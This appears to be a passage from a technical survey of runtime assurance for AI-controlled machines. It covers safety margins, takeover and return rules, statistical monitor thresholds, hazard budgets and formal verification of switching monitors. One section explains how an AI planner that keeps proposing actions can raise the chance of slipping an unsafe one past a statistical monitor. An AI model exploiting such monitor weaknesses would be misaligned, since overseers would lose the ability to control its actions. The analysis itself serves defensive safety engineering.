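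To allow for variation in braking force, ETCS engineers multiply the nominal deceleration by a correction factor for dry rails, chosen so that a single emergency stop will achieve at least the resulting deceleration with a stated probability. They can find the factor by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied brake components. Wet rails are still extremely hard to model, so a second factor comes from field tests of the system that stops the wheels from sliding. The European standard EN 17997, published by Slovenia's standards body (SIST, 2025), has separate entries for the brake response time, the time taken to cut off traction and each of the two correction factors.

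ERA warns that the nominal braking figure can contain a hidden margin, because engineers in some countries tend to estimate it cautiously. The correction factor then adds a second margin. ETCS therefore fixes the conditions for measuring nominal performance, including wheel wear, the track profile and which brakes are working. ERA also separates the reliability of the brakes from that of the computer. The computer's target of at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours covers only whether it commands the brakes when it should, not whether the train then slows down as predicted.

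A budget built this way can be too cautious. In *ETCS Braking curves*, Marek (2024) examined when the system would intervene on a 673-metre freight train and identified two assumptions the system could drop. One is that the train's speed or acceleration stays constant while the brakes build up, and the other is that the build-up time is always the same. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) describe changes to the 2023 specifications that bring the braking curves closer to how real trains behave. Because each assumption is a separate item in the calculation, engineers can revise one without changing the others.

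ETCS also makes caution less disruptive by using several thresholds. The driver first gets an indication, then a warning, and on some trains the ordinary service brake comes on before the emergency brake, because frequent emergency braking can damage trains and track. A designer could likewise give an AI controller a gentle backup with an early threshold and a harsh one with a late threshold.

Robotics researchers face the same choice in handling uncertainty about the state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) contrasts set-membership methods, which keep every state consistent with the readings, with methods that assign probabilities to states. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calibrates a margin directly on errors in the predicted value of the evaluation model, without modelling uncertainty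 about the state. The margin grows after recent poor predictions and shrinks after good ones. This avoids adding up many separate bounds, but a sudden change can cause harm before the margin grows enough. The next section covers thresholds set from observed error rates, along with other statistical evidence.

### Robust reachable sets

A monitor that simulates the backup allows for disturbances by computing a robust reachable set instead of a single path. This set contains every state the machine could reach under any disturbance within the stated bounds. The whole set must pass the safety test, and the backup must be able to keep the machine inside the terminal set under the same disturbances.

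Suppose the double integrator has exact sensors and perfect brakes, but a force of up to 0.05 may push it either way. At 1.2 seconds, the monitor calculates where the machine would stop after one more period of acceleration followed by full braking. It would stop 0.06 short without the push, and anywhere from 0.107 to 0.008 short with it. The whole range is safe, so the AI stays in control.

Most methods enclose such a set in a simpler shape, as in the advance analysis. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that finds an enclosing box from a single simulation of a system with twice as many variables, which is fast enough to use on board. The shape includes extra states, which can make the backup take over early. In the example, a shape that extended only 0.01 too far would appear to touch the obstacle. The monitor would then switch at 1.2 seconds, and without a push the machine would stop 0.31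 short of the obstacle. The wrapping effect makes this problem worst for a slow backup, which needs a long forecast.

Engineers can also build the disturbance into an explicit safe set. If the disturbance always acts towards the obstacle, the net braking is 0.95 instead of 1, and the evaluation model becomes −2x₁ − x₂²/0.95. This adds almost no computing time.

Either method fails if the real disturbance exceeds its assumed bound. For one family of command filters, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the machine stays in the original safe set when estimation errors are small. For larger errors, it proves only that the machine stays in an enlarged set, so the machine may cross the original boundary. Designers can allow for this by drawing the boundary further in. Hobbs and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer inside the true safe set and choosing a backup that brings the machine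 back inward if it enters the buffer. The double integrator's backup cannot do this during the approach, because full braking only keeps h constant.

### Returning control to the AI

An unlatched monitor, which returns control as soon as the danger test clears, can chatter. In the original example, the monitor switches to the backup at 1.3 seconds, when h is 0.12. As the machine slows, the threshold falls with its speed, reaching 0.10 at 2.4 seconds. The monitor then returns control to the AI, which accelerates again. One period later, h is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.14, so the backup takes over again. By 2.8 seconds, the machine is at rest only 0.01 from the obstacle. It has broken no rule but has used up nearly all the room the first takeover saved.

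A latched monitor avoids this by using a stricter test for return than for takeover. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. For the double integrator, the monitor could require enough room for five periods of full acceleration instead of one. The AI would then keep control for at least half a second after each return. From rest, this test requires 0.25 of room, so if the backup had stopped the machine 0.06 short of the obstacle, it would have to move the machine away before returning control.

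Desai and colleagues give a condition under which returning control to the AI is provably safe. They define a return region, inside the safe set, from which no controller could take the machine out of the safe set within two periods. If control returns to the AI only in this region, the AI cannot do irreversible harm before the monitor checks again and the backup can act. The proof does not assume that the AI has recovered from whatever caused the takeover.

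A second condition guarantees that control will eventually return to the AI controller. From every state in the safe set, the backup must bring the machine into the return region within a finite time and keep it there for at least one period. The safety proof doesn't depend on this condition, and some reasonable backups don't meet it. For example, a backup that can only brake may stop a car too close to a wall to be in the return region, and then someone else has to move the car.

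Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose the size of the return region. They note that a large region gives the AI more time in control but can cause more switching, while a small one leaves the cautious backup in charge for longer. The return test needs the same allowances for sensor error and delay as the takeover test, or a bad reading could return control to the AI too early.

Some designs add a minimum dwell time, for which a controller must stay in charge after a switch, because repeated switching can destabilise a machine even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose each controller reduces its own measure of the machine's error by 10 per cent per step, but changing controllers, and therefore measures, can double the figure. Six steps after a doubling, the figure would be 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06 times its value before the switch. After seven steps it would be 0.96 times that value,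 so the dwell time must be at least seven steps. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for linear systems, whatever order the controllers are used in.

Dwell-time proofs assume that every controller involved reduces the error, which nobody has shown for an unverified AI. Jäger and colleagues return control to the AI once their robot is well inside the core region, and argue that stability theory then makes dwell times unnecessary. That argument can cover switching between their verified backups, but not returns to the AI, which may steer the robot straight out again. Safety after a return still depends on the takeover test. The monitor must be free to take over from the AI at any check, so a minimum dwell time can apply only to the backup.

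*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) builds the same asymmetry into a design for self-driving cars. The takeover decision is quick and considers only the next step. The return decision is less urgent because the car is already under the safe controller, so it uses a slower search that simulates many possible futures. The search also penalises frequent switching. The takeover decision omits this penalty because it could delay a necessary intervention. The search maximises an expected score but does not prove that the return is safe, so a certifier would also want a condition like Desai's.

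Separate thresholds for takeover and return do not always make a difference. In simulation, Jäger and colleagues required the robot's error measure to fall to 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the core region's limit before returning control. The choice of percentage had no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed from its path, probably because the takeover boundary was already well outside the core region.

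### Checking the margins and revising them

Engineers usually start with system identification, in which they give the machine known commands, record its response and fit the model to the data. The remaining differences between the model and the data show how much disturbance and model error the budget must cover. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a more detailed model takes much work and may predict less accurately than the simple one it replaces. Flight or road tests then check the whole chain, including delays that no component test reveals.

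Jäger and colleagues show how far a margin can move between the model and the machine. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they deliberately reversed the main controller's steering. The monitor looked ahead by a chosen number of 0.05-second periods:

- In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, one period was enough in all 4,000 runs, although the robot came within 2 centimetres of the limit.
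- In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, five periods let the robot stray up to 1.22 metres. Ten kept it within about 0.8 metres on a circular path.
- On the real robot, one period allowed deviations of up to 11.4 metres. Ten periods still allowed 1.11 metres in one set-up, and only fifteen kept the robot within the limit in every test.

The look-ahead therefore had to grow from 0.05 to 0.75 seconds. For a later outdoor test with a neural network in control, Jäger and colleagues chose twelve periods, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres in three runs. This is encouraging, but the earlier tests on the real robot had not tried twelve periods. A look-ahead found by trial also combines slip, latency and every other error in one number, so when conditions change, nobody can tell which error has changed. Jäger and colleagues suggest replacing it with bounds on wheel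 slip, actuator delay and acceleration in the original analysis.

Their work also shows that reducing one error can increase another. The monitor estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Fitting to a long stretch of path smooths out noise but can hide a sudden bend and cause a missed detection. Fitting to a short stretch picks up the bend but reacts to noise and causes unneeded takeovers. They used the long stretch on the real robot, so their margin also had to cover bends that the monitor underestimated.

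Every margin is valid only for the machine and conditions for which engineers established it. A payload that makes the double integrator 10 per cent heavier cuts its braking to 91 per cent of the nominal value, which the allowance for weak brakes just covers. The allowance also covers an actuator worn by 5 per cent, but not both changes together, which cut braking to 86 per cent. A different sensor, slower software, a new kind of road surface or a retrained AI that can issue stronger commands should also prompt a new calculation.

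Some of these changes happen gradually, without anyone deciding to modify the machine. Operators can look for them by comparing every takeover with its prediction, including how long the backup took to act and how strongly the machine braked. If braking falls below the assumed minimum once, the budget is wrong, even if the machine stopped in time because its sensors happened to be accurate.

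## What statistics can show about a monitor

The margins in the last section assume that errors are bounded, for example that a position reading is never wrong by more than 0.1. Nobody can state such a bound for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. The network may usually be right to within a pixel but occasionally misplace the far end of the runway by more than a hundred metres. If a monitor relies on such a network, or was itself trained on examples, engineers can give a certifier only error rates.

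Some of these monitors use the uncertainty estimate that a network produces with each answer. Others detect unfamiliar inputs, such as images unlike any in the training data, because a network can be confident and badly wrong on them. Still others compare the machine's state with a safe set whose boundary engineers have learned from simulated runs. Each kind produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold that triggers the backup.

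### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the score averages 0 when no harm is coming and 8 on a demand, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The monitor decides 10 times a second, or 36 million times in 1,000 hours, and one of those decisions comes during a demand. The last two columns of the table give the total loss from both kinds of error over 1,000 hours, where an unneeded takeover counts as 1.

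| Threshold | Unneeded takeovers per 1,000 hours | Misses per 1,000 demands | Cost if a miss counts as 10,000 | Cost if a miss counts as 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1,140 | 0.03 | 1,140 | 1,143 |
| 4.5 | 122 | 0.23 | 125 | 146 |
| 4.75 | 37 | 0.58 | 42 | 94 |
| 5.0 | 10 | 1.35 | 24 | 145 |
| 5.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 63 | 622 |

At a threshold of 4.75, the false-alarm rate is about one in a million per decision. Over 36 million decisions, that gives about 36 unneeded takeovers, or one every 28 hours. Reducing this to one per 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36 million.

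The best threshold in the table is 5.0 if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded takeover, and 4.75 if it is 100,000 times as bad. Making demands ten times as frequent has the same effect as making misses ten times as costly, so an AI that makes more mistakes needs a more sensitive monitor. The general rule is to take over when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − p)C_F / (pC_M)

Here f₁(s) and f₀(s) are the probability densities of the score s on demands and at other times, p is the share of decisions that are demands, and C_F and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

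The rule is exact, but its inputs are uncertain. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution five standard deviations from the average, and few developers have enough data to check. Successive decisions are not independent because they use nearly the same sensor data, so the 36 false alarms might come in a few bursts, each causing a single takeover. This dependence also means that requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms by much less than it would if the errors were independent. The requirement delays every needed takeover by one decision period, and the margin budget has to cover that delay.

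How much a takeover disrupts the machine's work depends partly on how long the backup stays in charge. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) describes recovery controllers as safe but very likely to disrupt the machine's intended task. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates streams of 2,000 tasks in which an AI's failure rate jumps halfway through from 2 to 20 per cent. The monitor took an average of 55 tasks to detect the change, then handed the remaining tasks to a fallback that failed on 1 per cent of them. This reduced the average number of failures per stream from 219.9 to 40.6. After the jump, the fallback prevents about 0.19 failures per task, so it is worth using only if the disruption it causes per task does less harm than 0.19 failures would. When the failure rate rose only to 8 per cent, the monitor detected the change in just 45 per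 cent of the streams, after an average of 490 tasks.

### Setting the threshold from examples

Engineers can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the threshold from recorded or simulated runs. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, do this for a monitor that warns test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre in an aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor uses a linear model to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then scores that prediction by comparing its distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one.

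The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of the 50 unsafe runs. If the next unsafe run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. A threshold at the least alarming of the 50 scores therefore has at most a 1 in 51 chance of missing the next unsafe run. Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of data and tested it on 500 simulated runs, and its miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

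With 50 unsafe examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2 per cent unless the monitor always raises the alarm. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 unsafe examples. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate over the sets of examples the engineers might have drawn. With 999 independent examples and a fixed scoring rule, the threshold they actually get has a 37 per cent chance of missing more than 1 in 1,000 unsafe cases.

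Robot developers usually have many successful runs and few failures, so they tend to calibrate failure detectors on the successes. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two detectors calibrated this way, one for the robot's observations and one for its actions. When an alarm required both to trigger, they caught 91 per cent of failures with relatively few false alarms. A more sensitive variant caught every failure but raised false alarms very often.

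All these guarantees assume that the calibration runs and the new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new task, a new runway or a retrained AI can break that assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones and finds that the scores of successful runs stay much the same. This suggests that the thresholds may still be useful on unfamiliar tasks, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

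Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of one, a monitor that runs the test in every cycle will almost certainly raise a false alarm during a long run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead controls the false-alarm rate over a whole run. The certificate is a function B that is at least 1 wherever the machine breaks a safety rule and whose expected value never rises. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts at B = 0.1 has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever breaking a rule. But when engineers learn B from data, its expected value may rise in places they did not sample.

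The monitor tests the certificate by placing imaginary bets against it. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor fixes λ before it measures the change and keeps it small enough that the stake cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. With λ = 10, for example, a rise of 0.02 in B multiplies the stake by 1.2, and 17 such rises in a row take it past 20. If B alternately rises and falls by 0.02, the stake shrinks by 4 per cent every two steps.

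Cao and colleagues tested this method on a learned robot policy that acts on images and language. The monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, and together with a predefined intervention it reduced the number of unsafe runs. An alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, which can happen even when no harm is near. The method can therefore warn that a learned safe set is out of date, but the monitor still needs a separate test to decide when the backup should take over.

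### Checking a landing camera against the runway

Satellite-navigation receivers use a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. When a receiver has more satellites in view than it needs to fix its position, it can test whether all the signals agree. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt the idea to a camera that locates an aircraft relative to a runway. A neural network estimates where the runway's four corners appear in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The monitor then works in four steps:

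1. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
3. It divides each remaining disagreement by the network's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting.
4. It rejects the estimate if the total exceeds a threshold.

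The four corners give eight coordinates, and the position and orientation use up six, which leaves two for checking. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The total then exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 27.6.

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images. The network they chose for the monitoring tests had an average error of 0.8 pixels, and all their networks ran 30 to 60 times a second on a laptop. On the validation images, the totals closely followed the predicted distribution. They then moved the far end of the runway 184 metres in every image to imitate a mistake the network sometimes makes. The faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones.

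The threshold is very sensitive to the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues found these slightly too small and suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Without that correction, the totals would be 1.44 times as large as they should be, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm in a million would give about one in 15,000. However, larger standard deviations also let more faulty estimates pass. The validation set is far too small to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. Even if the monitor had raised no false alarm on any of the 1,261 images, that would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 420, with 95 per cent confidence. Any claim of a lower rate relies on the theoretical distribution.

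The check also depends on errors making the corners inconsistent with one another. If the network shifts all four sideways together, they fit a different aircraft position almost perfectly and the total stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and is impossible when they are perfectly correlated. An independent position sensor could catch such a fault.

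### Learning a boundary from simulated taxiing

Researchers from NASA and Boeing have learned safety boundaries for an aircraft that taxies itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steers. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes simulated runs from many starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50.

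Each run takes about three minutes, so the researchers use a statistical model to choose the most informative runs, which are mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. They then approximate the boundary with a simple shape such as an ellipse, which the monitor can check quickly.

The network was trained on images taken at 9 am, and the simulations also showed that it performed poorly in dimmer light and in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann added a rule that allows operation between 9 am and 2.30 pm. However, they report a drop in performance after 2 pm, and the earlier study found satisfactory results only until about 1 pm, so a certifier would want to know why the rule allows operation later than that.

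Dirt on the lens caused failures only in certain parts of the image, such as near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Rejecting every dirty image would cause many false alarms, so the monitor compares the position of any dirt with a risk map. The version by He and Schumann can also switch to a second network, which performs worse overall but tolerates dirt better, or to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable.

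The monitor reads its signals once a second and ignores brief deviations. One rule raises an alarm only when an aircraft near the right edge has pointed further right for more than 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off course, the aircraft would move nearly 9 metres sideways in that time. The rule also relies on the network's own estimates of position and heading, so a consistent error in those estimates could prevent the alarm. The two studies show how to build such a monitor, but neither reports how often it missed a failure or raised a false alarm, so a certifier has no error rate to use.

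### How many demands a test needs

If a monitor's true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, its probability of handling n independent demands without a miss is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. A test with 2,995 demands and no misses therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of demands needed with no misses is 3 divided by the target rate. To support the same conclusion, a test with one miss needs about 4,740 demands, and a test with two misses needs about 6,300.

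A good monitor can fail the test by chance. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 2,995 demands. If developers then fix the fault, they need another 2,995 demands, because the earlier ones tested a different monitor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about software generally, that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

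At one demand per 1,000 hours, 2,995 real demands would take 3 million hours, so engineers have to create demands by simulation or by injecting faults. A simulator that takes three minutes per run, like the one in the taxiing studies, could produce them in 150 hours. Making them independent and representative is harder. If the 2,995 runs are ten slight variations on each of 300 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 300 demands, which would support a claim of no better than about 1 miss in 100.

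Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with the assessor's prior confidence. They find that assuming that the tests are independent is sometimes cautious and sometimes not. A series of tests without failures can give less confidence than one with a few, possibly because an unbroken run of successes can be a sign that the tests were all alike. They also find that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system. Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing, but the certifier then has to accept that evidence too.

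### The hazard budget

The miss rate is one part of a larger calculation, the hazard budget:

rate of harm = demand rate × chance that the monitor or the backup fails + rate of common causes

A common cause is a single fault that both creates a demand and disables the protection. For example, a frozen position sensor could give both the AI and the monitor the same wrong position. Multiplying their separate failure rates would badly underestimate this risk, so the budget needs its own term for it. Learned monitors can be especially vulnerable to common causes. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), the monitor takes the same inputs as the component it checks, so one misleading image could cause both to fail.

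The budget should also include unneeded takeovers, because the backup can cause harm. If a car brakes hard for no reason, for example, the car behind may hit it. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Source of harm | Assumed rates | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 1 demand per 1,000 hours, 1 miss per 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million |
| Backup failures | 1 demand per 1,000 hours, 1 failure per 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
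| Common causes | Estimated directly | 1 in 10 million |
| Unneeded takeovers | 36 per 1,000 hours, 1 in 10 million harmful | 1 in 280 million |

The total is about one harmful event in 830,000 hours. A common aviation target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which is about 1,200 times stricter. In this example, the unneeded takeovers alone would exceed that rate.

To show that rate directly with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 10,000 machines running continuously for 34 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight. They calculate that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. To meet the target at 10 inputs a second, the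 software would have to fail on fewer than 3 inputs in a million billion. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one test program's bug-removal record and estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability.

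The hazard budget seems to avoid this problem, because engineers need to test the monitor only on demands. With one demand per 1,000 hours and no common causes, the budget allows the monitor and backup together to fail on one demand in a million. Testing for that rate takes about 3 million independent demands, which one processor could simulate in 35 days at one second each. But the result covers only the faults and conditions in the simulator. Butler and Finelli also warn that experiments cannot establish at these levels whether separately written programs fail independently, and any budget that multiplies small probabilities needs a similar independence assumption. The common-cause term is even harder to test, because nobody can measure a rate of one in a billion hours. Testing can support the parts of a budget that need only moderate failure rates, and the rest needs other evidence, such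 as a proof that certain faults are absent.

### When the AI changes

In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) expect one of the main benefits of RTA to be less assurance work when developers update the AI. They estimate that an update might need as little as a seventh of the usual work, since nobody would have to verify the monitor again. The switching proof supports skipping that verification, but a miss rate measured on the old AI's mistakes does not, because the updated AI may make different ones.

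Suppose an AI causes 100 demands per million kilometres, of which 90 are easy for the monitor and 10 are hard. The monitor handles all the easy ones and half the hard ones, so there are 5 accidents and the miss rate is 5 per cent. After retraining, the AI causes only 20 demands, but 12 of them are hard. At the old miss rate there would be 1 accident, but the monitor still misses half the hard demands, so there are 6. The vehicle therefore has one more accident per million kilometres than before, even though the AI causes a fifth as many demands.

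In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car to test whether further training of a controller can make its monitor less effective. They saved a neural network driver at successive stages of its training and paired each version with an emergency-braking monitor that used a separate laser sensor. Whenever the driver crashed without the monitor, they replayed the same journey and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. They found that further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the driver safer on its own but the car with its monitor less safe. Their car and driver were primitive, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. Because it can happen, the monitor's miss rate needs to be measured again after each retraining, unless the monitor has a guarantee that holds for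 any AI.

### An AI that can try again

Many AI planners propose several actions and use the first one that passes a check. Wan, Xie and colleagues examine how this affects a statistical monitor in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one in k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 per cent for 10 tries and 92 per cent for 50. This can happen without the AI trying to deceive the monitor, as long as it keeps proposing different actions.

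How much retrying raises the risk depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, retrying doesn't raise the risk. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the risk grows by 5 percentage points with each try, reaching 100 per cent at the twentieth. Designers who don't know how the errors are related could allow at most 10 tries and test each at 0.5 per cent, which keeps the total risk at or below 5 per cent. This makes the monitor reject more safe actions, and the 5 per cent limit no longer holds if the AI manages an eleventh try.

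Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor work out a set of acceptable actions before it considers any proposal. They call an action viable if it keeps the machine in the safe set. The error rate that matters is then the probability that the set of acceptable actions contains at least one unviable action. They prove in their first theorem that this equals the highest probability with which any AI could get an unviable action executed. An AI can do so only if the set contains such an action, and if it does, an AI with perfect knowledge would choose it.

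The chance of breaking a safety rule during a run is at most the sum of these risks over all decisions, plus the chance η that the design-time analysis of the backup does not hold. With 10 decisions a second and a risk of one in a million per decision, the sum reaches 3.6 per cent in an hour.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making a single statistical claim, that the error limits on the state estimate contain the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. The monitor then uses a fixed calculation to accept only actions that are viable from every state within those limits. The total risk is at most Γ + η, however many actions the AI proposes. The error limits have to hold for all the state variables at once. If 13 variables have independent errors and each has its own 95 per cent interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

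The bound holds even if developers replace the AI in the middle of a run, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The AI has no way round the monitor. Every action it executes comes from the approved set, and the backup acts whenever the AI proposes anything else.
- The AI cannot enlarge the set. A rule that skipped the check whenever the AI reported high confidence would amount to a way round it.
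- The backup and the state estimate meet their stated error rates whatever the AI does.
- A single monitor controls the only path to the actuators.

The third assumption rules out many thresholds that engineers set from examples. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal methods calibrated on one AI's behaviour don't by themselves give a guarantee for other AIs.

### When the monitor cannot tell two situations apart

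Their second theorem limits what any monitor can achieve with incomplete information. It concerns two possible situations and an action that is viable in the first but not in the second. For any monitor,

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The wrong-admission risk α is the probability that, in the second situation, the monitor's approved set contains an unviable action. The lost usefulness β is the probability that, in the first situation, the monitor fails to approve the viable action. The distinguishability δ is the largest difference, over all sets of monitor readings, between a set's probability in the first situation and its probability in the second. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both situations and 1 if they always reveal which situation is real.

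The car from the first section is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall that is now 35 metres away. It needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and just over 33 on a wet one. If it holds its speed until the next check, it will be 33 metres from the wall, which is enough room to stop on a dry road but slightly too little on a wet one. If a sensor reads "wet" on 90 per cent of wet roads and 20 per cent of dry ones, δ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so α and β must add up to at least 0.3.

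A monitor that lets the car hold its speed whenever the sensor reads "dry" achieves exactly that total, wrongly admitting the action on 10 per cent of wet roads and needlessly refusing it on 20 per cent of dry ones. A certifier would reject a 10 per cent risk. To reduce it to 0.1 per cent with the same sensor, the monitor could accept only 1 in 100 "dry" readings, chosen at random, but it would then refuse the action on 99.2 per cent of dry roads. The theoretical minimum at that risk is only 29.9 per cent, so achieving a low risk can involve far more needless refusals than the theorem requires.

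More readings help if their errors are independent, but not if the sensor cannot detect the difference between safe and unsafe conditions, as when a thin film of ice does not show up in camera images. In that case δ is 0 for any number of images, and a monitor limited to a wrong-admission risk of 1 in 1,000 must refuse the action in at least 99.9 per cent of the cases where it would have been safe.

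The theorem still allows safe operation when the monitor cannot distinguish the two situations, and Wan and colleagues describe three ways to achieve it. Designers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. The monitor can approve only actions that are viable in both situations, such as slowing down early enough to stop on ice. If no such action exists, it can hand control to the backup, which must be safe in either situation.

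## What machine-checked proof adds

Even after engineers prove a switching rule correct on paper, the software that implements it may reverse a sign, read an old sensor value or run out of memory. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024) point out in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that formal verification covers every execution of a program, while a test covers only the cases tried. They add that most software is too large to verify this way and that the work needs specialists. A monitor is better suited to formal verification than most programs because its designers keep it small.

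### A reversed inequality

A reversed inequality in the June 2022 preprint by Hobbs and colleagues shows what can go wrong. In the paper's damped-spring example, the evaluation model h is 1 at the centre of the safe set and 0 at its edge. The backup should take over when h falls below a small positive number ε, but Equations 22 and 23, read together, select the backup when h is at least ε. With ε = 0.1, the backup would run while the machine rested at the centre, and the AI would get control near the edge and keep it after the machine had left the safe set. Equation 24, for the monitor that simulates the backup's manoeuvre, has the same reversal.

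This is a misprint rather than a flaw in the method, since the sentence after equation 23 correctly describes the backup taking over near the boundary, and the algorithm later in the paper accepts the AI's command only if the next state is in the safe set. But a programmer who copied the equations would build a monitor that worked backwards.

A single test at the centre would reveal that mistake. Testing is less likely to reveal the error in the double integrator example, where the monitor waited for h to turn negative. That monitor decides correctly at every check except the last one or two before a takeover.

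### NASA's framework in PVS

In a proof assistant, engineers write definitions and a theorem, then guide a proof while the program checks every step. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center used the proof assistant PVS (Prototype Verification System) to prove a general theorem about switching monitors. They also used Plaidypvs, a PVS extension for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

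They write the whole system as a short program:

((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here α is the AI with the machine it controls, β is the backup with the same machine, and M is the condition under which the AI may continue. The question mark is a test, ∪ is a choice between two branches, and the star means the program repeats any number of times. m(α) means that the AI runs with at most time τ between checks of M. The program runs the AI while M holds and runs the backup when a check finds that M has failed.

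The theorem is that a safety property S holds on every run of this program, provided the engineers prove three smaller statements. They choose a condition G that describes the states from which the backup can cope:

- At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
- If the AI runs from a safe state with checks at least every τ, S still holds afterwards, and so does either M or G.
- If the backup starts in a state where G holds, S holds for as long as it runs.

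These correspond to the start, switching and backup conditions of the paper proof. PVS has checked the step from the three statements to the theorem, so engineers with a new machine have to prove only the statements. Both mistakes described above would make the second statement false. With the reversed inequality, for example, the AI could start at h = 0.05 and leave the safe set before the next check. The engineers could not finish the proof and would have to find out why.

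The AI can remain a black box because Plaidypvs allows parts of a system to stay undefined. In the automatic-braking example, a car starts from rest and must stop at least a distance D from a wall. Slagel and colleagues assume only that the AI's acceleration is positive and never exceeds A, and that the backup brakes with a deceleration of A. The proof therefore covers any neural network whose commands cannot make the car accelerate harder than A.

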